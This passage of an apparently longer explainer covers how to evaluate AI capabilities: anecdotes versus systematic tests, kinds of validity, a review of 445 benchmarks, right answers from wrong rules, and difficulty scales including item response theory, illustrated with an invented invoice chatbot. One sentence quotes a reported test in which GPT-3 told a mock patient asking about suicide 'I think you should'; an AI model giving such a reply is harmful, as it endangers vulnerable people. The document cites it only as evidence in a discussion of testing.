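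OpenAI gave a much larger demonstration on 6 October 2026, when it released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, containing solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that the three withdrawn preprints shared a sign error. Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) wrote in *New Math from OpenAI* that the model had worked on about 4,000 problems, mostly from a single prompt each.

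A valid proof of a theorem is valid no matter how many other problems the model tried or failed to solve, and unlike a correct multiple-choice answer, it is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. It matters more whether the proof has been checked. The Xena Project (November 2026) reported in *...and the proof is checked in Lean* that about 45% of the papers came with code that lets a computer verify the proof.

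A mathematician who wonders whether the model would help with the next problem needs to know how many problems OpenAI tried. If it had tried 400, 372 results would mean that the model nearly always makes some progress. It tried 4,000, so the rate is about 9%. That rate includes partial progress, so the rate for full solutions is lower. Using more than one prompt per problem might have raised the overall rate. The 9% also averages over problems of very different difficulty, and it applies to a new problem only if that problem resembles the 4,000.

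### What people conclude from one answer

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, tested how far people generalise from one of a language model's answers. They asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and then asked about the first question again. They collected 18,972 such judgements, with questions from 79 tasks in MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard.

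For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not change their estimate. When they did, wrong answers had more effect than right ones. A program the researchers trained on the survey predicted a change of mind 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. Some of its predictions also reflected difficulty. For example, it predicted that a right answer to a basic question about colours would hardly affect people's expectations about a hard chemistry question, but that a wrong one would lower them. A careful reader of the earlier table of likelihood ratios would respond in roughly the same way.

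People's expectations still misled them in some cases. After seeing a correct answer to a puzzle about footballers swapping positions, people raised their estimate for a nearly identical puzzle, which Llama-2 70B, a Meta model, then got wrong. Vafa and colleagues also calculated how well people would choose when to use each of eight models if they relied on such expectations. GPT-4 ranked best for people willing to use a model at 50% confidence, but worst, by a small margin, for those who required 99%, because its good answers made people too sure of it. Those models are now old, and the ranking isn't evidence about current ones. The same overconfidence could still occur, since a model that is right more often gives its users more reason to stop checking.

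*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 people used a simulated assistant for a series of questions on grammar, travel planning and pictures. The assistant's accuracy was fixed for each task. Within a task, people revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as the evidence warranted. They also partly carried their estimates over to the next task, even though it was a different kind of work. Someone whose estimate was ten points higher at the end of one task began the next with an estimate three to four points higher.

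*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which 577 people saw ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five errors. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one error to 21 cents after five. Bids after errors on simple diagrams (23 cents) and complex ones (25 cents) did not differ significantly, although the researchers had expected errors on simple diagrams to put people off more. Earlier work had found that errors on easy tasks lower people's estimates of accuracy. The participants here may have had less need to draw conclusions from any single failure because they saw ten results and a summary of the error rate.

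### What an anecdote can settle

A single example can refute a claim that something is impossible. If someone holds that no pattern-matching program will ever put the lipstick on the fox, one picture of a fox in lipstick refutes the claim, and a larger sample would add nothing. One example can also refute a claim that a model never does something dangerous. Marcus cites a test by the company Nabla in which GPT-3 told a mock patient who asked about suicide, "I think you should." That response is reason enough for anyone planning a medical chatbot to stop, whatever the failure rate turns out to be.

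Anecdotes are also cheap, and outsiders can collect them. OpenAI never gave Marcus and Davis the research access they asked for in 2020, so they relied on about 150 runs by a colleague who had it. They still identified an unreliability that other researchers went on to document. And an anecdote can reveal a kind of task that no benchmark contains, because benchmark authors can only include what occurs to them. (One benchmark, Humanity's First Exam, began from failures that had gone viral.)

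However, selective examples can make nearly any model look brilliant or hopeless, as the earlier calculation with twenty tries showed. An anecdote also doesn't show which ability it is an example of. Marcus makes this point using the psychologist John R. Anderson's argument that many different mechanisms can produce the same output. The person who posts an example usually also judges whether the model passed. Alexander counted three passes for Imagen, but people without a stake in the result counted only one when they looked at the pictures. Once an example becomes famous, it is also a less reliable test, because later models may have trained on it.

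The case against relying on single examples seems stronger to me for most of the questions people have about AI. One example can disprove a claim that a model never or always does something. But an accounts office wants to know whether a chatbot gets 80% or 99.9% of its invoices right, and at either rate the office would find plenty of successes to show a colleague.

### From an anecdote to a test

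An anecdote is still a good place to start, because it provides a first test item and a guess about why the model gave that result. Building a fuller test from there is fairly simple.

1. Write down the exact prompt, the model version, the settings, the date and the number of tries, including the ones nobody posted. In *Some more GPT-3 Experiments* (2022), Davis tells readers that his examples are "somewhat cherry-picked for failure" and that he left out about ten correct answers to one story.
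2. State what the example is supposed to show, in a form that could prove false. "GPT-3 can't tell a dangerous drink from a safe one" is testable. "GPT-3 has no idea what it's talking about" is much harder to test.
3. Write new items, including some with the opposite answer. Marcus and Davis also tried their juice prompt with bleach, suntan lotion and lubricant. At a temperature of zero GPT-3 put the drinker in hospital each time, and they marked all three as successes. Next to the death by grape juice, these look less impressive, because GPT-3 may have been supplying the same sort of ending whatever went into the glass.
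4. Add easier and harder versions. For the pictures, that means starting with two objects and one relation between them, then adding one detail at a time.
5. Fix the number of tries and the marking rule before running anything, and give the marking to people who have no stake in the result.
6. Run every item on every model in the comparison, including the items that the old model got right, and publish the count for each. "Nine, two, none, none and none out of ten" tells a reader far more about DALL-E 3 than "two prompts out of five".

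## Stating the claim and the tasks it covers

A tester should write down the claim before choosing questions, because the claim determines which questions belong in the test, how to mark them and how much evidence is enough. Without a written claim, readers can take one result as support for whatever claim they already had in mind.

### One score, three claims

Suppose a model scores 90% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems that need only basic arithmetic. Citing this score, one person reports that the model answered 90% of these problems correctly, another that it can do school mathematics, and a third that it can reason.

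When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it gave a score of 87% on GPQA as its evidence of graduate-level reasoning. GPQA has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Reuel, in *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, points out that one reader might take the score to mean that Claude can write a research paper, and another that it can help with high-school homework. Reuel doubts that multiple-choice questions in three subjects support even Anthropic's claim of graduate-level reasoning.

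*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) separates the object, the claim and the evidence. The object is what the claim is about, and it may be a criterion or a construct. A criterion is something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the questions in a particular algebra textbook. A construct is an abstract quality, such as mathematical reasoning, that they can only measure indirectly. The claim is what someone asserts about the object, and the evidence has to match it. In an example from Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a test of arithmetic may support the claim that a model can serve as a calculator, but hardly the claim that it is intelligent.

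| Claim | Object | Evidence needed besides the 90% |
|---|---|---|
| It scored 90% on these problems | A criterion, measured directly | A correct answer key and sound marking |
| It can do school mathematics | A wider criterion: success across the syllabus | Questions from the rest of the syllabus, or data showing that GSM8K scores predict success on them |
| It can reason | A construct | A definition of reasoning, agreement with other tests of it, and reasons to rule out recall as the explanation |

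### Kinds of validity

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a particular reading of a score. It therefore belongs to the inference, and the same test can be valid for one claim and invalid for another. The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote in 1955 that "one does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences". Salaudeen and colleagues use five kinds of validity from psychology:

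- Content validity asks whether the items cover everything the claim covers. GSM8K has no geometry to speak of, so it has poor content validity for school mathematics.
- Criterion validity asks whether the score agrees with a result that people already trust, or predicts one they care about. For GPQA, that could mean checking whether models with higher scores also do better in real graduate exams.
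- Construct validity asks whether the test measures the ability that its authors name. The parts of the test should correspond to the parts of the ability. Scores should rise and fall with other tests of the same ability (convergent validity) and should not simply follow a different one, such as memory (discriminant validity).
- External validity asks whether the result holds in other settings, for instance when the model has to answer without a list of options.
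- Consequential validity asks what happens when people act on the score, for example if an employer replaces staff because of it.

If the claim is about exactly what the tester measured, content and external validity matter most. A claim about another measurable result also needs criterion validity, and a claim about a construct needs all five kinds of validity.

Convergent validity is harder to establish for language models than for people. Larger models tend to do better on nearly everything, so scores on two benchmarks can correlate because both track size. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied psychologists' usual statistical method to scores from a public leaderboard, and the main "ability" it identified appeared to be a stand-in for size. A statistical model that separated size from ability fitted the scores better. A correlation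 between a reasoning benchmark and a mathematics benchmark is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that they measure the same thing.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how well benchmark authors deal with these problems. They started with 46,114 articles from the proceedings of six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a language model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read the remaining articles and kept 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark. They answered 21 questions about each benchmark, covering the ability it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring and its authors' claims.

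| Finding | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The authors define what they are measuring | 78.2% |
| They use complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| They select at least some items at random | 17.1% |
| They take items only from data that was easy to obtain | 12.3% |
| They use uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| They offer evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |

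Nearly half of the definitions (47.8%) were of contested ideas, such as harmlessness. The 53.4% includes every paper that offered some evidence, whether or not it was convincing. These percentages are approximate because two reviewers who coded the same 46 papers agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference.

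Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, suggest how weak definitions get into benchmarks. Social scientists turn a broad idea into an explicit definition, then build an instrument and take measurements, but machine-learning researchers often skip the definition.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations:

1. Define the ability precisely, and measure its parts separately if it has several.
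2. Keep other skills, such as following a strict answer format, from affecting the score.
3. Choose items that represent the whole task. The AIME, a mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its authors choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how it will do with awkward numbers.
4. When reusing an older dataset, report its weaknesses and compare results on the old and new versions.
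5. Check for contamination and hold some items back.
6. Report the sample size and the uncertainty, and use statistics to compare models.
7. Analyse the errors to see whether they come from the ability in question.
8. Explain why the test is a good measure of that ability.

They also applied the list to GSM8K. They judged the benchmark generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but wanted more clarity when people extend the result to logical reasoning.

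### Right answers from the wrong rule

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, thinks AI researchers should learn from people who study babies and animals. Those scientists also have to work out what a mind can do without assuming that it resembles an adult human's. Mitchell's *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, based on a keynote lecture at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, sets out six principles:

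1. Watch for your own tendency to see human qualities in machines.
2. Doubt every explanation, including your own, and run control experiments to test the alternatives.
3. Vary the items to see whether the ability holds up.
4. Be curious about how the system arrives at its answers.
5. Separate performance from competence.
6. Study the errors, and value negative results.

Mitchell illustrates control experiments with Clever Hans, a German horse that answered sums by tapping a hoof. A commission concluded in 1904 that the horse's abilities were genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then showed that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when Hans couldn't see the questioner's face. Hans had been reading people's expressions to know when to stop tapping.

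In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), from Mitchell's group, studied how models get their answers to 480 puzzles from the ConceptARC benchmark. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The models received the grids as numbers that stood for colours, and had to state the rule as well as give the resulting grid. OpenAI's o3, with a programming tool, got 75.6% of the grids right, compared with 73% for people who saw the puzzles as pictures.

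The researchers then judged the stated rules. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was wrong or that fitted the examples through a feature the puzzle's designers didn't intend, compared with about 7% of people's correct grids. In one puzzle, the answer was the colour in the middle of the grid. Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right colour, but its rule was to list the least common colour codes and take the second-smallest number. Numbering the colours differently could break that rule without changing the puzzle.

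The gap between o3 and people is somewhat uncertain because the researchers could not classify about 19% of the rules that people gave with correct grids. If all of those were also unintended or wrong, which is unlikely, the human figure would be 26%. Grid scores can also understate how often a model finds the intended rule. When o3 received the puzzles as pictures, it stated the intended rule for 40.0% of them but drew only 29.2% of the grids correctly.

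In a later experiment, Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, asked five models to use each puzzle's rule in five other ways: write it as a program, pick out examples that broke it, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work backwards from a result. Models passed all five tests on a share of puzzles 25 to 52 percentage points below their ordinary scores. The ranking also changed. MiniMax M2.5 beat Kimi K2.5 on the ordinary puzzles by 72.9% to 63.4%, but passed all five extra tests on only 20.6% of the puzzles, against Kimi's 38.6%. Requiring five successes instead of one explains some of the drop in scores, but not the change in ranking. Which model is better therefore depends on whether the claim is about solving the puzzle or being able to use its rule.

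### Does a test of useful work need a theory?

An accounts office may reasonably not care what rule the chatbot follows, as long as the totals are right. Salaudeen and colleagues cite two educational researchers, Robert Lissitz and Karen Samuelsen, who defended a similar position in 2007. In their view, a test that reliably predicts the result someone needs can be valid for that use even when nobody agrees on which ability the test measures.

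An older version of this argument comes from hiring. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (National Academies, 1991) describes how Wernimont and Campbell objected in 1968 to using tests as signs of an underlying disposition. They recommended looking for examples of the required behaviour in an applicant's past work or, failing that, setting a work sample, which is a piece of the job itself, such as a page to type for a typing job.

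This view seems right to me when the items are a fair sample of the work, the conditions match those of the job and the claim covers only that work, because the firm is then measuring what it wants to know. The argument weakens once the work changes. Claude's colour rule would keep giving right answers to that puzzle as long as the numbering stayed the same, and a work sample with the same numbering would never expose the rule. To predict how a chatbot will handle a tax rule that no past invoice contains, the firm needs some idea of how the chatbot gets its totals. A claim that a model can reason depends on a theory from the start, since nobody can draw a random sample of all reasoning.

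Even with a work sample, evaluators have to decide what to measure. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against outcomes such as speed, which can improve without any gain in skill. An office that only timed its chatbot would count a fast but wrong total as a success.

### Specifying the invoice test

In the invented example, the colleague claimed that the chatbot "can do the firm's invoicing arithmetic". The firm must turn this into something it can measure. *A shared standard for valid measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* offers a template: the amount of a concept in a population of instances. Here the concept is a correct total, the amount is how often the chatbot gives one, and the instances are the firm's invoices.

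| Decision | The invented firm's choice |
|---|---|
| Task domain | Invoices of 5 to 80 lines, with discounts and tax, that the firm sent in the past twelve months |
| Conditions | One named version of the chatbot; the invoice pasted as text with its total removed; zero-shot; no calculator or other tools |
| Right answer | The exact total, to the cent |
| Success rate needed | At least 98% |
| Outside the claim | Scanned invoices, foreign currencies, and whether the prices themselves are correct |

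The conditions should match how the office will use the chatbot. A chatbot that can run a calculator program is in effect a different system, so if employees will have that version, the firm should test it.

"The exact total" also needs a rounding rule. With three lines of 1.12 euros each and 20% tax, rounding the tax on each line gives 0.22 three times and a total of 4.02 euros. Adding the lines first gives a tax of 0.67 and a total of 4.03. Unless the prompt states which method the firm uses, the test will count some correct arithmetic as wrong.

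The required success rate depends on the cost of mistakes. Suppose it costs the firm 1 euro in wages to total an invoice by hand and 50 euros to correct a wrong total that has reached a customer. If the employee's totals are always correct and the chatbot is free, using unchecked chatbot totals saves money only when fewer than 1 in 50 are wrong, which gives the 98% requirement. A firm whose mistakes cost less could accept a lower rate. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) likewise says of AI systems generally that no single accuracy threshold suits every use, and that assessors should, where they can, set the standard of evidence before testing.

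A chatbot that averages 98% can still have a serious weakness. If 5% of the firm's invoices have more than 40 lines, the chatbot could reach that average by getting every shorter invoice right and 40% of the long ones wrong. The firm therefore decides in advance to report results for long invoices separately, so it needs to choose enough test invoices at each level of difficulty.

### Two common errors

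People often define the domain after seeing the results. Suppose the firm tests 50 invoices and the chatbot gets 46 right. The four failures turn out to be the only invoices with two tax rates. Someone suggests excluding such invoices as unusual, which raises the success rate from 92% to 100% with no new answers. But the narrower domain was based on these results, so they can't also test it. Leaving two-rate invoices to an employee may be sensible, but the firm still needs to write down the narrower claim and test it on fresh invoices. Scott Alexander made a similar mistake when he switched from people to robots in the bet on five pictures.

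The other error is to claim more than the items test. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) gave models ten test grids for each puzzle, all with the same rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid in 93% of the puzzles but all ten in only 23%. Someone who saw one correct grid and concluded that the model had worked out the rule would often have been wrong. The colleague with the five-line invoice made the same mistake, and the firm could repeat it by announcing after a successful test that the chatbot can do the bookkeeping. Bookkeeping also includes noticing that a supplier has billed twice for the same lamp, which this test doesn't cover.

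## Choosing tasks at graded levels of difficulty

The invented firm wants to report long invoices separately, so it needs a way to say how hard an invoice is before the chatbot sees it. Counting the lines is the obvious one. There are at least four others, and they can put the same tasks in different orders. For one long invoice, the grades might look like this (all of them invented):

| Way of grading | The invoice's grade | How the firm gets it |
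|---|---|---|
| A property of the task | 40 lines | By counting |
| Human working time | 12 minutes | By timing clerks |
| Expert rating | "Hard", from easy, medium and hard | By asking a bookkeeper |
| Item response theory | 1.3 | From many models' results on many invoices |
| Rubrics of mental demands | Quantitative reasoning 2, volume 3 | By comparing the invoice with written descriptions of each level |

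### Counting, timing and asking an expert

Counting lines, digits or steps takes almost no effort. The tester knows each item's grade before running any model, can write new items at any missing level, and doesn't have to regrade anything when a new model comes out. But the count is only useful if the property being counted causes failures. Length does make sums harder, as the tests on long numbers showed, but it hardly matters for general-knowledge questions. Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, estimated the difficulty of all 14,042 questions in MMLU's test set from the answers of 1,000 models. The number of words in a question explained less than 1% of the variation in difficulty. Even a program given the whole question and its answer options explained only about 13%.

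A count can also mix up two kinds of difficulty. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise made of ten simple additions, which is marked correct only if all ten answers are correct. It is much harder than a single addition but requires no more mathematics. They call this amalgamation, and an 80-line invoice is largely a case of it. A chatbot that gets the invoice wrong may know how to multiply a price by a quantity and still make a mistake somewhere in eighty repetitions. Concluding that it can't do long invoices is therefore different from concluding that it can't do arithmetic.

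Evaluators can use human working time to compare unrelated tasks, such as preparing a tax return and fixing a software bug. The research organisation METR uses it to express models' abilities as time horizons. Measuring it is expensive because it requires paying skilled people to do every task, and the result depends on who those people are.

Holmes and Schmitt (2026), in *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, show how much a measure of difficulty based on human solving times can depend on which solvers are counted. Project Euler is a website of mathematical problems that people solve by programming, and it records how long after publication each registered user first got the answer. Holmes and Schmitt compared these times with 3,840 attempts by AI systems at 50 problems. Measured by the fastest solver's time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had an even chance of solving problems that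 took people 2.7 hours. Using the average of the fifty fastest raises that figure to 107 hours, even though the model's answers are exactly the same. Some of the slower solvers had probably just started days late, so Holmes and Schmitt settled on the five fastest, which gives 4.3 hours.

Experts can quickly take account of things that no count captures, such as an oddly worded discount clause. *Easy2Hard-Bench* (Ding, Deng and colleagues, 2024) lists several benchmarks that use expert ratings. MATH, a collection of high-school mathematics problems, has five levels, and GPQA averages two experts' ratings on a four-point scale. These scales are coarse, and they record how hard an expert thinks a question is. Ding and colleagues preferred to calculate a numerical difficulty for each problem from people's results. They used the percentage of students who solved each problem, which some mathematics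 competitions publish, and the ratings that chess and programming sites keep of their users and puzzles.

### Estimating difficulty from right and wrong answers

Item response theory does the same with models' results, and estimates the models' abilities along the way. The one-parameter version is the formula used earlier to compare a weak and a strong model. The two-parameter version adds a discrimination *a* for each item, and setting *a* to 1 gives the one-parameter version again. With *θ* for the model's ability and *b* for the item's difficulty, the two-parameter formula is

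$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains difficulty and discrimination using a curve of the chance of success, which rises with ability. Difficulty is the curve's horizontal position, and discrimination, *a*, is its slope. If an item has difficulty 0 and *a* is 0.5, models with abilities of −1 and 1 have success chances of 38% and 62%, so one answer is weak evidence of which model gave it. If *a* is 2, the chances are 12% and 88%, and one answer is much stronger evidence.

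Nobody knows the abilities or the difficulties at the start, so both have to be estimated from the same table of answers. The small invented table below uses 1 for a correct total and 0 for a wrong one. Its last row and column hold the estimates from the one-parameter formula.

| | Invoice 1 | Invoice 2 | Invoice 3 | Invoice 4 | Number right | Ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1.29 |
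| Model X | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model Y | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Model Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1.29 |
| Number right | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | | |
| Difficulty | −1.29 | 0 | 0 | 1.29 | | |

The calculation goes like this:

1. Make a rough guess from the totals. Model W has one right answer and three wrong ones, and the natural logarithm of 1/3 is −1.10, so that is its first ability. Model Z gets 1.10, and X and Y get 0. For invoices, use wrong answers over right ones, which gives −1.10 for invoice 1 and 1.10 for invoice 4.
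2. Put these guesses into the formula. Model W's chances on the four invoices come to 50%, 25%, 25% and 10%, so it should get 1.1 invoices right on average. It got 1.
3. Adjust all the numbers until every model's and every invoice's expected total equals its actual total. This happens at 1.29 and −1.29, where W's four chances (50%, 21.5%, 21.5% and 7%) add up to exactly 1. No other values make the observed table more probable.

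The formula depends only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero point is arbitrary, and here the averages are set to zero. The fit can also reveal unexpected results, such as model Z's wrong answer on invoice 1, the easiest, where the fit gave Z a 93% chance of success. Someone should look at that answer, because either Z has an odd weakness or the invoice has a flaw.

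In a complete table like this, the one-parameter formula ranks the invoices in the same order as a count of right answers. It is more useful when the models have answered different items. Suppose only W and X try a fifth invoice, only Y and Z try a sixth, and each pair gets one right answer out of two, so both invoices have a success rate of 50%. Because Y and Z are the stronger models, the formula rates the sixth invoice as harder. If the models' abilities are held fixed, its difficulty is 0.65 and the fifth's is −0.65. *BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) used the two-parameter version to combine results from several benchmarks with only 51% of the possible answers.

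The method can't place an item that every model fails, because any sufficiently high difficulty fits equally well. Liu and colleagues left such tasks out of one benchmark for this reason. The method also needs many models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) warns that difficulties estimated from tens or hundreds of models can be much less precise than those from large samples of people.

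Paquin and Jain split 1,000 models at random into two halves, and the item difficulties estimated from each half agreed almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.99). But the models came from only 50 combinations of base family and size, so each half contained models closely related to those in the other. The agreement therefore doesn't show that the difficulties would hold for a new kind of model. A firm with one chatbot to test can't use this method unless someone else has already run many models on its items.

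### Rubrics of mental demands

Zhou and colleagues wanted difficulty levels that do not depend on which models took the test. They wrote 18 rubrics, each describing what a test item demands at levels from 0 (nothing) to 5 or more, with three example questions per level. Eleven rubrics cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover knowledge of different fields. The other two cover atypicality (how unlikely the item is to have appeared in books or online) and volume (which reflects how long a competent person would need). For example, a puzzle about where someone will look for a marble that was moved without her knowledge might be level 4 for understanding other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning.

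OpenAI's GPT-4o used the rubrics to assign levels to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of items, its levels agreed well with the consensus of five people (0.86 on average, where 1 is perfect agreement). Fifteen models were then tested on all the items.

To measure a model's ability in natural science, for example, they take the items on which no other demand is higher than the one for natural science. They fit an S-shaped curve to the success rates at each level, and the ability is the level at which the curve passes 50%. For Llama-3.1-405B, a large Meta model, it was 4.3. The model therefore has an even chance of success at level 4.3 and a better chance at lower levels, though it can still fail there.

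That model got 62% of those natural-science items right. If someone added hundreds of copies of the level 5 items to the set, its score would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3, because its success rate at each level would not have changed. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to the high jump. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is much more useful than knowing that they cleared 85% of their attempts, because the 85% depends on how high the bar was.

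The levels also helped to predict success on individual items. For each model, Zhou and colleagues trained a small program to predict success from the 18 levels and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. They scored the program by the probability that it rates a random item the model got right above a random item the model got wrong, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| What the program had not seen in training | Score, averaged over the 15 models |
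|---|---|
| The item | 0.84 |
| The item's whole task | 0.81 |
| The item's whole benchmark | 0.75 |

A language model trained on the text of the questions did equally well on new items from familiar tasks but fell to 0.79 on new tasks. Training it took 300 hours on a graphics processor instead of four seconds on a laptop. On new benchmarks, the predictions worsened most for reasoning models, which most people now use.

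Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the version published in *Nature*, reports a prediction accuracy of about 88% on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. The closest figure in the 2025 preprint is a score of 0.88 for GPT-4o on new items from familiar tasks. On new tasks, its score was 0.85. These scores are not the share of predictions that were correct.

One objection is that the method relies on a language model to judge how hard questions are for language models. Prunty and colleagues reply that the grading model only applies descriptions written by human experts, and that others have checked such grading against people's. This seems fair as long as someone keeps checking, especially on unfamiliar material. A more practical limit for the accounts office is that the scales are general. Nearly all its invoices would get the same low grade for quantitative reasoning. They would differ mainly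 on the volume scale, and a line count measures volume more finely.

### Where people and models disagree

Tasks that are hard for people can be easy for models, and the reverse. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, measured how often this happens. They used item response theory to estimate how difficult the questions in six benchmarks were for models, based on results from more than 4,300 models for each benchmark. They used rank correlation to compare these estimates with measures people use, such as school grade, expert ratings, answer length and the number of reasoning steps. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that two measures put the questions in the same order, and 0 would mean that they are unrelated.

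Most of the correlations were close to zero. The number of reasoning steps correlated with model difficulty at 0.49 in GSM8K but −0.08 in MATH. Answer length correlated with it at 0.56 in MATH but −0.28 in MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. Newer models that were not used to make the difficulty estimates did steadily worse from the easiest tenth of the questions to the hardest, so the estimates were not just noise.

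Liu and colleagues found nearly the opposite on METR's tasks, where the logarithm of human working time accounted for 81% of the variation in how difficult tasks were for models. Each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.3 times as much human time. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) reported a result between these two, with a rank correlation of about 0.42 when it used difficulty for models to predict human time on 1,676 tasks.

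How widely the tasks vary in difficulty probably explains much of the conflict. METR's tasks range from single steps on a computer to AI research projects, so even a quite crude measure can separate them. The questions in a school science test are much more alike, so whatever makes one a little harder for a model can easily outweigh the difference in grade level. Human measures of difficulty therefore sort tasks into broad levels reasonably well, but they are a poor guide to the order of items within a level.

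The Project Euler results add that people and models may agree on the order but not on the distances. As human solving time rose, the AI systems failed more often. But the text they had to generate for each correct answer, which is a rough measure of effort, grew more slowly than human time for 20 of 25 systems. When a problem took people ten times as long, GPT-5.4 needed only about 4.4 times as much text. (The fits include only problems that a system solved at least half the time, so they leave out the ones that defeated it.)

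Holmes and Schmitt suggest that people spend much of their time writing and debugging code, which models do quickly. The time a person needs could also be a poor guide to how hard an invoice is for a chatbot. A long column of figures takes a clerk a while, whereas a credit note in the middle of an invoice takes no extra time but could still cause the chatbot to make a mistake.

### Can one scale order tasks for every model?

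Both forms of item response theory above predict that the more able of two models is more likely to succeed on every item. The earlier reversal between long sums and letter strings contradicts this.

In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals in the answers of 1,348 models to 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard. A small Phi model answered 3,253 items correctly and a DeepSeek model 3,239, but on 2,158 items only one of the two was right.

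Two models can disagree this often even if a single scale describes both perfectly. On items that each model has a 70% chance of getting right, exactly one of them will succeed 42% of the time, and here that happened on 37% of the items. But a single scale can't explain the pattern in the disagreements. The Phi model got 92% of the questions on adjective order right and the DeepSeek model 56%, while on geometric shapes the DeepSeek model led by 56% to 22%. With 250 questions in each task, chance can't account for this reversal.

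Some of the pattern has little to do with difficulty. In one task, models judge whether a person in a story is telling the truth. A model called BgGPT got all 122 questions right where the answer was "yes" and none of the 128 where it was "no", and another model did the reverse. Both would score about 50% and get medium ability estimates from an item response fit, though each may have given the same answer every time.

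Luo and colleagues then estimated how much each model gained or lost from which questions it happened to answer correctly, and ranked the models again with that effect removed. The Phi model dropped from 396th to 814th place, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. These were extreme cases. Half of the models moved by 61 places or fewer.

One scale can still be a good approximation. Paquin and Jain estimated each model's ability separately for the science and mathematics questions in MMLU and for the rest, and the two estimates had a correlation of 0.965. Two scales predicted held-back answers better than one, even though they ranked the models in much the same order. The difference matters more when choosing among the top models. About 22% of the 50 models that were best at science and mathematics were not among the 50 with the highest overall scores.

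No scale orders all tasks by difficulty for all models, but a tester doesn't need one. Within one kind of task, a scale such as the number of lines only has to put easier items before harder ones for the models being compared, and the tester can check this against the results. Each kind of task should have its own scale and its own results.

### How the mix of levels can reverse a ranking

Even with a good scale, an average score depends on how many items come from each level. If model A gets 95% of easy items and 20% of hard ones right, and model B gets 90% and 40%, A has the higher average only when more than 80% of the items are easy.

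| Mix of items | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% easy, 10% hard | 87.5% | 85% | A, by 2.5 points |
| 50% easy, 50% hard | 57.5% | 65% | B, by 7.5 points |

The models are the same in every row. They score equally when 80% of the items are easy, and A scores higher when the share is larger. Someone who reads only that A scored 87.5% and B 85% can't tell that B gets twice as many hard items right.

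Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) generalize this in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*. They treat a benchmark as a distribution over a difficulty scale from 0 to 1, in which each item adds equal weight at its own difficulty. They represent the intended use as another distribution on the same scale, and measure the mismatch as the average distance items would have to move to turn one distribution into the other.

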